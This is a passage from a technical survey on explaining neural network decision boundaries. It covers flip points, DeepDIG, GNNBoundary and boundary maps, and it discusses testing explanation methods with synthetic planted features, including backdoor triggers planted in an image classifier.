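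In a set of 1,200 space shuttle records, the segments between two of the classes formed two groups. One feature had the largest weight in the first group and another in the second, and both mattered where the groups met. The two-unit network's boundary has the same structure. A single local explanation would have shown only one part of this structure.

The second example was a robot that follows walls using 24 distance sensors and chooses among four steering commands. The tool used only one segment to separate "slight left turn" from the other commands. It used four for another command. Three of these relied on the same three sensors, and the fourth ran in a very different direction.

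Both examples describe how labelled data separate, not how a particular model separates them. Ma and Maciejewski suggest explaining another classifier by training support vector machines to imitate it, but they don't test how well this works. Their segments also separate one class from all the others, so a boundary explanation for A and B would need to take the neighbours from those two classes only. The number of segments depends on the 90% threshold, since a lower threshold would merge more of the bends.

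### Choices that change the explanation

All these methods require choosing a neighbourhood size. Cong and colleagues show that no fixed size suits every input, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to the edge of its cell. OpenAPI avoids the choice by shrinking the neighbourhood, but it describes the input's own cell, which may not contain a boundary. Starting OpenAPI from a boundary point would solve this for piecewise linear models that return precise probabilities.

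When the fit is only approximate, a smaller neighbourhood makes it more accurate but explains less of the boundary. ABLE's average fidelity fell from 0.908 to 0.890 when the radius grew from 0.2 to 1, and a more general explanation may be worth that small loss of accuracy. Another option is to keep the larger neighbourhood and fit a boundary that bends, as *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does with a piecewise linear model, but this makes the explanation longer.

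The distance measure can determine which features appear in the explanation. In the two-unit network, the input (−0.5, −1) is 1.5 from the piece x₁ = 1 and 2 from the piece x₂ = 1, so the explanation is that x₁ is too low. If we record x₂ in units twice as large, the second distance shrinks to 1 and the explanation becomes that x₂ is too low, even though the model has not changed. Giving every feature the same standard deviation is a reasonable convention, but a change of one standard deviation in age may not be as small as one in cholesterol.

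The sampled points may also be unlike any real input. Khadka and colleagues encoded categories as whole numbers and then changed them by fractions, so a mushroom in their sample could have a cap colour between two categories. The problem would be worse with photographs, because the boundary of an ordinary image network is so close to most images that an attack would find changes too small to see, and the fitted hyperplane would describe those changes. Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE only on tabular data and suggest using a measure of visual similarity for images.

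A latent space keeps the points closer to real pictures but introduces its own errors. Habaragamuwa, Oishi and Tanaka (2021), in *Achieving Explainability for Plant Disease Classification with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders*, trained their classifier directly on the latent numbers, so rebuilding a picture could not change the classifier's prediction. They fitted a linear classifier to pairs of points on either side of the boundary between diseased and healthy leaves. They showed the most important features as series of pictures in which the leaf gradually became healthy. In most series the green areas grew, and in some the brown patches shrank.

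The rebuilt leaf images lost some detail, and the changes right at the boundary were so faint that viewers needed the wider series to recognise them. In one series, an apple leaf with rust showed signs of a different disease as it changed to a healthy leaf. Habaragamuwa and colleagues think this happened because the latent feature captured variation across all the classes. A viewer could easily have mistaken those signs for part of the difference between rusted and healthy leaves.

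## Examples that lie on the boundary

A fitted hyperplane is a list of weights, and Habaragamuwa and colleagues had to turn theirs into pictures before viewers could interpret it. We can also start with pictures by looking for boundary examples, which are inputs where two classes tie or nearly tie for the top score. If a network gives 4 and 9 equal scores for a digit with a half-closed loop, the loop is probably part of what separates the two classes.

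Karimi and colleagues set two conditions for a good boundary example. The network must give the two classes almost the same probability, and the input must resemble real data. The second condition matters because a network learns its boundary from its training data. Most possible inputs to an image classifier look like noise, and a tie on one of them reveals little about how the network distinguishes 4s from 9s.

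### Stopping at the boundary

Boundary examples are easy to confuse with adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that the model misclassifies) and counterfactuals (similar inputs with a different prediction). Both of those lie beyond the boundary, and a counterfactual may lie far beyond it. For example, the classifier that labels an animal a camel if x, the sandiness of the ground, is positive might receive the input (3, 1), where the second number is the size of the hump. The nearest boundary example is (0, 1), which differs from the input only in sandiness. A counterfactual that looks like a typical cow might be (−3, 0), which also differs in hump size, even though hump size doesn't affect the prediction.

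Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that the closest counterfactual is not well defined. A sandiness of −0.1 changes the prediction, −0.01 is closer and also changes it, and there is always a closer value that does the same. However, there is a closest tie, at x = 0.

The difference can be large. For one image, a common type of attack, limited to changes of length 0.5, produced an adversarial example 0.494 away, while the closest tie that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found was only 0.178 away. For another image, the closest tie was 2.14 away, so the same attack could not have succeeded.

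### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any point on the boundary between two classes a flip point. To find the flip point closest to an input x of class A, with B as the foil, they solve an optimisation problem:

minimise the distance from p to x, subject to score of A at p = score of B at p, with no other class scoring higher at p.

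The last condition is easy to overlook. In the three-class example with scores x, −x and y, take the input (3, 1). Without the condition, the closest tie between A and B is (0, 1), at a distance of 3, but the prediction there is C. With the condition, the closest tie is the origin, at a distance of 3.16. The original formula required all other classes to score strictly lower, which excludes the origin. This input then has no closest flip point, because any allowed point can be replaced by one nearer the origin, which is also closer to the input. Their later work allows other classes to tie.

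A search algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the closest boundary point, because it can get stuck at one that is only closer than its neighbours. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried several algorithms on images of ships and planes and nearly always got the same point, which suggests that it was the closest. However, they described each image with only 200 numbers, and the search would be harder with thousands of pixels.

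They also trained two networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One network labelled an 8 as a 3 with 98% probability. The flip point between 3 and 8 was 0.16 away, while the next closest, between 3 and 5, was 0.56 away. For every misclassified digit close to the boundary, the closest flip point led to the correct class or tied with one that did. More than 73% of the wrong labels had a probability of at least 80%, so a short distance to the boundary was a much better warning than a low probability.

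Images near the boundary also seem to influence its position most. A network trained on the 9,463 images closest to their flip points reached a test accuracy of 97.9%. Training on random sets of the same size gave 96.2% on average, and training on the images furthest from their flip points gave 90.6%.

Single flip points of images are disappointing explanations, though. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network mistook an image of a ship for a plane. They show the image beside its closest flip point, and the two are hard to tell apart by eye, so a viewer learns nothing from the flip point even though it meets both of Karimi and colleagues' conditions.

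Combining many flip points helps somewhat. For each misclassified ship, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took the change that led to its flip point, and they then computed the main pattern in these changes. The pixels with the largest weights in this pattern often covered the prow. The researchers also report that the changes needed only 162 independent directions for planes and 170 for ships, out of a possible 2,304. These low figures suggest that a few features account for the mistakes, but they may simply reflect the small sample. The network made a little over 300 mistakes on the test images, and the number of independent directions can never exceed the number of images.

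### Flip points for tables of data

Even a small change is easy to interpret when the input consists of features such as a person's age and income. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, add constrained flip points, which allow only some features to change. One network predicted that a woman with a credit-card bill of $3,913 would default. If only the current bill could change, the prediction would not flip until the bill reached −$2,310,000. A reasonable model would predict no default at a bill of zero. The network classified 81.8% of new cases correctly, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed this flaw. The flip point is nothing like a real customer, so it shows what the network does outside its data but little about how it separates the customers it normally classifies.

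Another network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade, changing his race never moved the probability by more than 0.0007, so race seemed irrelevant. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then held his education fixed and computed the closest flip points. His age had to rise to 41.9 if he was Black but only to 32.4 if he was Asian, with smaller differences in working hours. A network's probability can be so close to 0 or 1 that changing the inputs hardly moves it, and comparing flip points then reveals influences that are hard to see in the probability. This is only one person, however, and the search may have come nearer to the true closest flip point for one race than for the other.

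### DeepDIG

Karimi and colleagues' method, DeepDIG, generates boundary examples between two chosen classes in three steps:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild pictures of class A so that the classifier assigns them to B. Its training minimises the difference from the original picture plus 0.8 times a penalty for any class other than B.
2. A second autoencoder learns to alter these new pictures slightly so that the classifier assigns them to A again.
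3. A binary search along the line between the two altered pictures stops when the probabilities of A and B differ by less than 0.0001. It gives up if it reaches a third class.

The whole procedure then runs again from B to A, because the boundary may look different from the other side.

The third step could use any picture from each class, so Karimi and colleagues tested whether the first two steps helped. They compared DeepDIG with searches between random pairs of training images and between pairs with the closest features. The table shows how often each method found a tie, for the digits 1 and 2 and for photographs of cars and birds.

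| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| Digits, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Photographs, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| Photographs, GoogleNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

The simpler searches often ran into a third class. When they succeeded, they produced a blend of two pictures, such as trousers superimposed on a pullover. DeepDIG's digits look real, but its photographs lost their colours.

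Boundary examples look real because they look like the class they started from. Karimi and colleagues generated examples for all 45 pairs of digits on one small network. The examples that started from 4 look like ordinary 4s whether the other class is 0 or 9, so a person looking at one could not guess which other digit the network scores equally. Requiring a small change from a real picture keeps the example realistic, but it also favours changes too faint to explain anything.

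### Measuring the boundary with examples

Karimi and colleagues use their examples mainly to measure how complicated a boundary is. They draw lines between pairs of boundary examples, classify evenly spaced points along each line, and divide the number of changes in the prediction by the number of points. The convolutional networks for digits and clothes scored 0.037 and 0.035, about twice the fully connected networks' scores of 0.018 and 0.017. The measure counts any change of class, so a line that passes through a third class also raises the score.

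Among the pairs that include 0, the score was highest for 0 and 9 and lowest for 0 and 5. Karimi and colleagues find this reasonable because 0 and 9 both contain a loop. But 6 and 8 also contain loops, so the shared loop is at best part of the reason.

Their other measures concern the last feature space. They fit a hyperplane to the features of the training images and check how well it classifies the boundary examples. For the convolutional network on digits, the hyperplane correctly classified 99.2% of ordinary test images but only 39.7% of the boundary examples. They interpret low accuracy as a sign of a complicated boundary, although they had defined the measure the other way round. Neither reading is convincing, because the network's own boundary between two classes is exactly flat in that space. The network's probabilities for the two classes differ by less than 0.0001 on a boundary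 example, so even a slight difference between the fitted hyperplane and the network's own boundary could put the example on the wrong side.

### Making the difference visible

Other researchers have trained image generators to produce changes that people can see. Many use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One such method, ExplainGAN, turns an image into a similar one on the other side of the boundary and produces a mask of the pixels that changed. Its training penalises masks that are large or scattered. For ultrasound images showing two views of the heart, it mainly changed the right ventricle and the shape of the membrane around the heart, but not the right atrium.

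These images are counterfactuals, since training rewards a high probability for the new class. But the generator is also trained against a network that compares its images with real ones, so a generator that turns camels into convincing cows will remove the hump even if the classifier uses only the sand. The penalty on large masks discourages unnecessary changes but doesn't rule them out. To find out which changes matter, an experimenter would have to make each one separately and measure the margin.

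In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) generate a series of images that crosses the boundary. They use StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can generate images of every ImageNet class, and fit a linear map from a classifier's second-to-last layer to the numbers that control the generator. This lets them change the classifier's features step by step, from pug towards chihuahua, and generate an image at each step. Another network outlines parts such as ears and eyes so that a program can measure them.

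At the boundary, the probability of chihuahua jumped, but the pictures just before and after it looked the same. The explanation came from the whole path, along which the dog's ears grew steadily while their brightness rose until shortly after the boundary and then levelled off. On the path from border collie to chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. A single boundary example would have shown none of these changes, so it seems better to show boundary examples as part of a series.

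The linear map may also add features that the classifier ignores. If chihuahuas in the generated images have both large ears and pale fur, a classifier feature that responds only to fur will also help predict ear size, and changing that feature will make the ears grow. Wehrheim and colleagues restrict their analysis to generated images because generators cannot yet reproduce the full variety of real ones.

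Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have made such work easier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) notes that GANs usually handle only one type of image, such as faces, and that GAN-based explanations typically require training a new model for each classifier. Its method instead uses an existing text-to-image model and looks for the attributes that most influence a classifier. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the classifier itself. The model reconstructs an image once for each possible diagnosis and predicts the diagnosis with the smallest error. It can also redraw a melanoma as healthy skin, or a chest X-ray with less sign of disease. Using one model for both tasks reduces the risk that a separate generator adds features of its own, but the approach can't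 explain a classifier that a hospital already uses. Both methods produce edited images or counterfactuals rather than images that lie on the boundary between two classes.

### Choosing which examples to show

A few pictures can easily misrepresent a boundary that runs through thousands of dimensions. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues try to choose representative ones. They train a GAN to generate images that a two-class network classifies with low confidence, produce 15,000 of them and keep those near the boundary. They then group these images by the network's features and show the most central image from each group.

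For a network that separates 7s from 1s, all the selected images lacked part of the 7's upper stroke. The images also varied in rotation, whereas a comparison set included two that were nearly identical. The missing stroke is a plausible and easily understood explanation of how the network tells the two digits apart. Gomes and colleagues support this explanation with heat maps, but a better test would be to draw the stroke back in and measure how the margin changes.

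This was also the case with the clearest groups among the 15 they tried. On average, they discarded 86% of the generated images for being too far from the boundary, and the ones they kept were much less realistic. Grouping also can't make up for gaps in the generator's output. If the GAN never produces ambiguous images with a crossbar, for example, no group will contain one, even if such images occupy much of the boundary.

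### GNNBoundary

*GNNBoundary* (Wang and Shen, 2024) generates boundary examples for networks that classify graphs. It first finds which pairs of classes are adjacent, because classes that don't share a boundary have no boundary examples to find.

To test a pair of classes, the algorithm repeatedly draws one graph from each and follows the straight line between them in the last feature space. The class regions are convex there, so the line either crosses directly from one class to the other or passes through a third class. The share of direct crossings is the degree of adjacency, and Wang and Shen call two classes adjacent if this share exceeds 0.8. Using 10,000 pairs of graphs each time, they found that 3 of 6 class pairs were adjacent in an artificial dataset, 2 of 3 in a dataset of scientific collaborations and 6 of 15 in a dataset of enzymes.

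This is stricter than the usual sense of adjacency, because a single direct crossing proves that the two regions meet in feature space. In the three-class example, the line from (3, −1) to (−3, −1) goes directly from A to B, while the line from (3, 1) to (−3, 1) passes through C. If half of the sampled lines were like the second, the algorithm would classify A and B as non-adjacent, although they share an infinitely long boundary. The degree is better understood as how often a line leaving A enters B next. A direct crossing also doesn't guarantee that any actual graph has the features found at the crossing point.

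The search for a boundary example then needs an objective. An obvious choice is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the probabilities are from a target, here 0.5 for each of the two classes. Wang and Shen object that this can lower the score of one of the two classes, which may remove features typical of that class. Their objective never lowers the score of A or B. It raises the score of either class only when that class isn't currently the highest, and it lowers the scores of all classes other than A and B. The table compares one step of each method, where α and β are constants that the user sets.

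| Class | Probability | Cross-entropy | GNNBoundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | lowers the score, strength 0.2 | no change |
| B | 0.2 | raises the score, strength 0.3 | raises the score, strength 0.64α |
| Third class | 0.1 | lowers the score, strength 0.1 | lowers the score, strength 0.01β |

GNNBoundary's strengths are (1 − p)² for A and B and p² for the others, where p is the class's probability.

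A graph either has an edge or doesn't, so it can't change gradually. The method therefore gives each possible edge a probability and adjusts these probabilities. It also penalises graphs with too many edges, increasing the penalty while the graph is near the boundary and relaxing it otherwise. The search ends when the graph is small enough and the classifier gives both classes probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55.

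Over 500 graphs for each adjacent pair, the average probabilities were between 0.47 and 0.53. The stopping rule guarantees averages close to these, so the success rates are more informative. Within 500 steps, GNNBoundary found a boundary graph in 57% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair, and cross-entropy did so in 25% to 100%. The gap was widest for one pair of enzyme classes, at 75% against 25%.

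The graphs are hard to interpret. In the artificial dataset, where Wang and Shen knew which pattern defined each class, some features made sense, such as more edges when one of the two classes had a densely connected pattern. But they concede that the graphs don't fully match what people would expect, and attribute this to a difference between the network's rules and ours. That may be right, since the network could have learned a shortcut. However, nothing in the objective requires the graphs to resemble real ones, so the search may have found odd graphs on a part of the boundary far from any real graph. DeepDIG has the opposite weakness, because its examples are so close to real ones that they can't be told apart.

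Wang and Shen also compute a complexity score for each boundary from the spread of the generated graphs in the last feature space. The score is 1 if the graphs spread equally in all directions and 0 if they all lie along one line. They conclude that the artificial dataset has the simplest boundaries, with scores below 0.000001. But every boundary in that space is flat, so the score can't measure how much a boundary bends. Scores this low mean that the 500 graphs varied almost entirely along one line, so a user who looked at all of them might still have seen only a small part of the boundary.

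### Maps of the boundary

A two-dimensional map can show many examples at once, but it can't preserve all the distances in a space of many dimensions. For example, 51 points can all be equally far from one another in 50 dimensions, but at most three can in a plane. Karimi and colleagues use a two-dimensional projection to describe one network's boundary examples as intertwined with real images, but points that are far apart in feature space can overlap in such a projection.

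*EBBE-Text* (Delaforge, Azé and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for networks that sort texts into two classes. The tool draws the boundary as a vertical line and places each text to the left or right according to its predicted class. The more certain the prediction, the further the text is from the line. Horizontal position therefore shows class and certainty, which matter most for a boundary, while vertical position only keeps similar texts together as far as possible.

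To build the map, the tool moves each text's features perpendicularly onto the network's hyperplane, which creates artificial boundary points. It links these points to similar texts and to each other, then splits the result into small neighbourhoods. The user can select a text and follow a path of similar texts across the boundary to see which differences in wording go with a change of class. The artificial points have no words, and there may be no text that would produce them.

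The horizontal distances show probabilities, so they keep the right order but not the right proportions. A margin of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a margin of 10 gives 0.99995, so two texts with these margins would appear side by side even if one were twice as far from the boundary in feature space. Delaforge and colleagues criticise earlier maps for skewing distances, but their own map also skews them for confident predictions, though not much near the boundary.

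### Reading an example as a rule

People who receive a nearby example may take it for a rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old whose bank refuses a loan and suggests raising the account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. The applicant may also assume that the same advice holds for similar people. If the boundary is complicated, all three assumptions can be false. The paper argues from examples that applicants reason this way and doesn't test it, but the assumptions are natural.

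Even people who produce explanations can mistake a flip point for a threshold. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary illustrate their reports with an invented defendant whom a model would release on bail if he were "54 years old or older". A flip point at 54 shows only that the prediction switches at that age. Some lines between images crossed the boundary between ships and planes several times, and the bail prediction could likewise switch back at an older age.

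Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if every input in some box around it also gets the new class, and stable around the input if the same change works for everyone in some box around the original person. They prove that a counterfactual gives some reliable information about how the model behaves, which they call being informative, if and only if it has at least one of these properties.

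An example exactly on the boundary always fails both tests, because some inputs arbitrarily close to it still have the old class. A flip point therefore shows where the prediction changes, but it is poor advice for someone who wants to change the prediction. That person needs an example some distance beyond the boundary and a description of how far an input can vary from that example and still get the new class.

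Explanation cards provide this description in plain language. In one example, a model refuses a loan, and the suggested change is to have savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also do as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job could alter the decision. The model is a decision tree, so such ranges are easy to read from it. For a neural network, the provider would have to prove that the class stays the same throughout the range, as Labbaf and colleagues do for their regions.

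## Testing explanations with synthetic features

Suppose one method explains a network's boundary between huskies and malamutes by the shape of the ears, and another explains the same boundary by snow in the background. At least one explanation may be wrong, but it's hard to tell which from real photographs, because nobody knows in advance which features the network uses.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations automatically and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They point out that an explanation may look strange because the method failed or because the network really relies on something strange, such as snow.

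Removing the snow from the photographs would help, but something has to replace it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that the replacement can leave traces or produce inputs unlike any the model has seen. The black pixels in masking tests cause the same problem. If a program draws the pictures, the experimenter can redraw them without the feature.

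### The test in steps

1. **Plant a feature.** For example, draw a small grey stripe in most training pictures of class A and few of class B. Keep everything else equally common in both classes, so that the network has no other way to tell them apart.
2. **Check that the network relies on it.** After training, redraw each test picture with the stripe added or removed, and record how much the margin between A and B changes. If it hardly changes, the network ignores the stripe and a faithful explanation should too.
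3. **Run the explanation method** without telling it about the stripe.
4. **Score the result**, for example by the share of the total weight that the stripe receives.
5. **Repeat with a control.** Train a second network on pictures where the stripe is equally common in both classes, check that this network ignores it, and explain the same test pictures again. The stripe should now receive almost no weight.

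The control detects methods that respond to the picture instead of the network. This is a real risk because *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is about the class. A method that always marks conspicuous stripes would pass the first four steps and fail the fifth.

### A version for pairs of classes

Testing a boundary explanation requires at least three classes. With only two, a method that explains class A in general can be mistaken for one that explains what separates A from B. The table describes a suitable set of pictures. The three features occur independently of each other within each class, and the classes are equally common.

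| Feature | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Effect of adding it on the margin between A and B | Effect on the margin between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 90% | 10% | 90% | +4.4 | 0 |
| Dot | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 | −4.4 |
| Frame | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 | +4.4 |

The last two columns describe the best possible classifier, whose margins are logarithms of probability ratios. A stripe contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the margin between A and B, and its absence contributes ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, so adding a stripe raises the margin by 4.4. The dot and the frame are equally common in A and B, so they contribute nothing to this margin.

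An explanation of the boundary between A and B should therefore include only the stripe. The frame is the feature most likely to be included by mistake, because it appears in most pictures of A and makes A much more likely, but it does exactly the same for B. A correct explanation of A's probability would include all three features. The test pictures should have a frame and no dot, since otherwise C can score at least as high as A.

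A trained network will not match these numbers exactly, so the experimenter should measure the network's actual values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with removable beaks, wings and other parts. They define a part's importance as the model's output for the whole input minus its output without that part. Using the margin between A and B as the output gives each part's correct importance for this pair of classes, including the effect of any mistakes the network has learned.

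### Graphs with shared patterns

In the published experiment closest to this design, Bajaj and colleagues tested RCExplainer on three classes of graphs. Every graph contained two planted patterns, or motifs, and each pair of classes shared one motif.

| Class | First motif | Second motif | Third motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |

The method was used to explain a graph of class 1 twice. It marked the first motif when class 2 was the foil and the second when class 3 was the foil. It ignored the shared motif both times, and the behaviour reported for the other classes was similar. Removing the marked motif lowered the network's confidence in class 1 and raised its confidence in the foil, so the network relied on that motif.

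This is the right kind of evidence, but Bajaj and colleagues illustrate the result with only one graph and give no score over many graphs. The test also covers only half of the difference between the classes. Class 2 differs from class 1 by lacking the first motif and having the third, but RCExplainer can only choose among edges already in the graph. Deleting the first motif leaves only the second, which fits both classes equally well. To produce a typical class 2 graph, the experimenter would also have to add the third motif.

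Bajaj and colleagues give scores for a simpler task, in which a network classifies the individual nodes of a large graph and the motifs are houses, cycles or grids. RCExplainer's accuracy in telling motif edges from other edges was between 0.916 and 0.993 on four datasets, while GNNExplainer, an older method, scored between 0.729 and 0.862. Another method, PGM-Explainer, was slightly better than RCExplainer on one dataset, at 0.926 against 0.916.

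Scoring explanations this way assumes that the network uses the whole motif, which Bajaj and colleagues call a reasonable approximation. A network might recognise a house by its roof alone. An explanation that marked only the roof would then be more faithful than one that marked the whole house, but it would get a lower score.

### Boundaries form along useful features

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues planted a single feature in synthetic data to see where a network would put its boundary. They made 10,000 inputs with 100 dimensions. In one direction, the two classes had fixed values 5 apart, and the other 99 directions contained only noise with a standard deviation of 1. (The published formula puts the classes 10 apart, but the measured distances fit only 5.) They then rotated the data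 at random, which spread the feature over all 100 dimensions. A network with ten hidden layers of 500 units classified every test input correctly.

For 1,000 inputs, they searched for the smallest change that would switch the prediction, allowing changes only in certain directions.

| Directions allowed | Median distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| The planted direction | 2.50 |
| All 99 other directions | 12.36 |
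| Three random dimensions | 27.90 |
| Three random dimensions perpendicular to the planted direction | 102.0 |

The boundary was halfway between the classes in the planted direction and much further away in the others. But the distance of 12.36 was still finite, so the network was somewhat sensitive to the noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that even a linear model would show some of this sensitivity. If the boundary were a single hyperplane, the ratio of the first two medians would imply a tilt of about 11 degrees from the ideal position. A faithful explanation would then give the noise a little weight, and a scoring rule that required exactly zero would penalise that explanation.

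The last two rows show that a poor choice of features can easily hide the planted one. Three random dimensions contain only a small part of the planted direction, so the distance within them is over ten times as large as in the planted direction. Explanations in terms of separate pixels may also hide a feature spread over a whole picture.

The researchers also changed the features in real images. Any image is a sum of patterns ranging from coarse to fine. For handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the boundary was much closer in the directions of coarse patterns than in those of fine ones. To find out whether this difference came from the data or the type of network, they swapped coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks. The distances largely swapped too, so the difference came from the data.

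For an ordinary network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the boundary was about equally close for coarse and fine patterns. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a new network on the same photographs with the fine patterns removed, its boundary was far away in those directions. Its accuracy on the original photographs was only about three percentage points lower. The ordinary network classified 27.45% of the photographs correctly once the fine patterns were removed, so it had been relying on them even though a network could be nearly as accurate without them.

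### When two features both work

Another experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows why the second step of the test is necessary. They gave each input two features, either of which could determine the class alone. The first separated the classes by a small gap. The second alternated them along a line, with the class changing every 10 units over twelve positions.

When the first feature's size was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it and learned the alternating pattern. A person would probably expect the network to use the first feature, since a single hyperplane can separate the classes along it. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the first feature. Its test accuracy was 100% throughout.

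Suppose an experimenter had planted the first feature at a size of 0.1 and not noticed the second. The experimenter would have inferred from the perfect accuracy that the network had learned the planted feature, and so would have marked a faithful explanation as wrong. Changing each feature separately would have revealed the mistake.

### Flowers with a known boundary

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* introduces computer-drawn irises to test whether a method can recover a boundary that the experimenters chose. Five numbers determine each picture: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. A flower belongs to class A if it meets both of these conditions, and to class B otherwise:

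- 0.33 × (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5
- 0.33 × (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4

The boundary therefore consists of parts of two hyperplanes, and sepal width is irrelevant. After training on 4,000 pictures, a network classified 98.75% of 2,000 new ones correctly. Vlassopoulos and colleagues conclude that the network's boundary must be very similar to the planted one. High accuracy is better evidence here than in the previous experiment because the five numbers vary independently, so the network cannot use one as a substitute for another.

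They explained 50 pictures with each method and compared the weights in each explanation with those of the planted hyperplanes. The table gives the average cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Method | Similarity to the nearer hyperplane | Similarity to the better-matching hyperplane |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary approximation | 0.858 | 0.925 |
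| LIME with the same attributes | 0.570 | 0.719 |
| CEM-MAF, which generates a contrasting example | 0.458 | 0.640 |
| One linear model for all flowers | 0.403 | 0.454 |

Similarities of 0.925 and 0.719 correspond to angles of about 22 and 44 degrees, so fitting the line at the boundary made a considerable difference. But neither column is quite the right measure. A flower can fail both conditions, and crossing the nearer hyperplane then leaves it in class B, so the first column penalises an explanation that correctly points to the other hyperplane. The second column scores each method against whichever hyperplane it matches best. A fairer score would use the nearest point where the prediction switches.

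Vlassopoulos and colleagues also ran a version without pictures or a network, applying the methods directly to the five numbers and the planted rule. The similarity to the better-matching hyperplane was 0.998 for boundary approximation and 0.773 for LIME. LIME was at some disadvantage because the rule output only zeros and ones, not probabilities. Still, the results were close to those of the first experiment, which suggests that most of LIME's error there came from LIME itself rather than the network.

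*XAI-Units* (2025) argues for handcrafted models of this kind more generally. A trained model is never perfect, so correct answers derived from synthetic data may not apply to it, but they do apply to a model that the experimenter wrote. The disadvantage is that a handcrafted rule may be much tidier than anything a network learns. Testing both a handcrafted and a trained model, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues did, helps show whether an error comes from the explanation method or the network.

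### A boundary with two explanations

The feature that separates two classes can differ from one part of the boundary to another. In *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reflect this. Their dataset, Jagged Boundary, has two clusters of points in a plane. Each cluster contains both classes, but one coordinate separates them in the first cluster and the other coordinate separates them in the second. An explanation counts as correct if it gives the relevant coordinate the larger weight. The researchers repeated the test with increasingly noisy data, retraining the classifier each time.

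Integrated gradients had the highest accuracy. SAGE did poorly because it produces one ranking of the features for the whole dataset. The clusters are equally large, so a single ranking can be right for only half of the points. A single hyperplane fitted to the entire boundary would have the same limitation.

The correct answers in this test come from the data rather than the classifier. With enough noise, the classifier may start to use the wrong coordinate, and an explanation that reports this faithfully will score lower. The test suits Hill and colleagues' purpose, since they wanted to use explanations to learn about data. To test faithfulness to the classifier, they would have to change one coordinate at a time and measure the effect on the margin.

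### Triggers planted in photographs

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted features in a full-sized image network. They altered a small share of the photographs in ImageNet and continued training a ResNet50 on the dataset, so that twelve triggers led to wrong predictions. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, four were textures applied to the whole photograph, and four were ordinary objects already in it, such as a fork.

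Four of the triggers worked only on photographs of one particular class, which makes them features of a pair of classes.

| Trigger | Original class | New prediction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green star | wallet | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | red wolf | goose | 92.0% |
| Jellybean texture | piggy bank | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood-grain texture | ladle | capuchin | 82.0% |

To prevent these triggers from working on every class, the researchers added each one to an equal number of photographs from other classes without changing the labels. They then checked whether the network relied on each trigger by measuring how often the trigger changed the prediction.

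The first test covered 16 methods that highlight important pixels. Casper and colleagues gave each method photographs with a pasted trigger and measured how well the highlighted area matched the trigger's location. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so matching its score is no evidence that a method shows what the network uses.

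The second test was harder because the methods had no photographs containing the triggers. Nine methods generated or searched for images that would produce the wrong prediction, and people tried to identify the trigger from these images. Each method had 100 participants, who chose from eight options for each trigger, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, participants were right less than 50% of the time on average, and no method worked for the textures.

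This study did not test any explanation of the boundary between two chosen classes, although the triggers in the table would suit such a test well. If a photograph shows a wallet with a green star on it, an explanation of why the network predicts orangutan rather than wallet should identify the star. The explanation should give the star little or no weight when it appears on a photograph of something else.

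### Are planted features too easy?

Casper and colleagues warn that training on altered images tends to link the trigger very strongly to the prediction, so a planted trigger may be much easier to find than a real fault. Their own success rates support this. The pasted pictures and textures changed the prediction in at least 82% of cases, while the natural objects did so in only 31% to 43%. A real network may combine dozens of weak cues, each with less influence than the fork.

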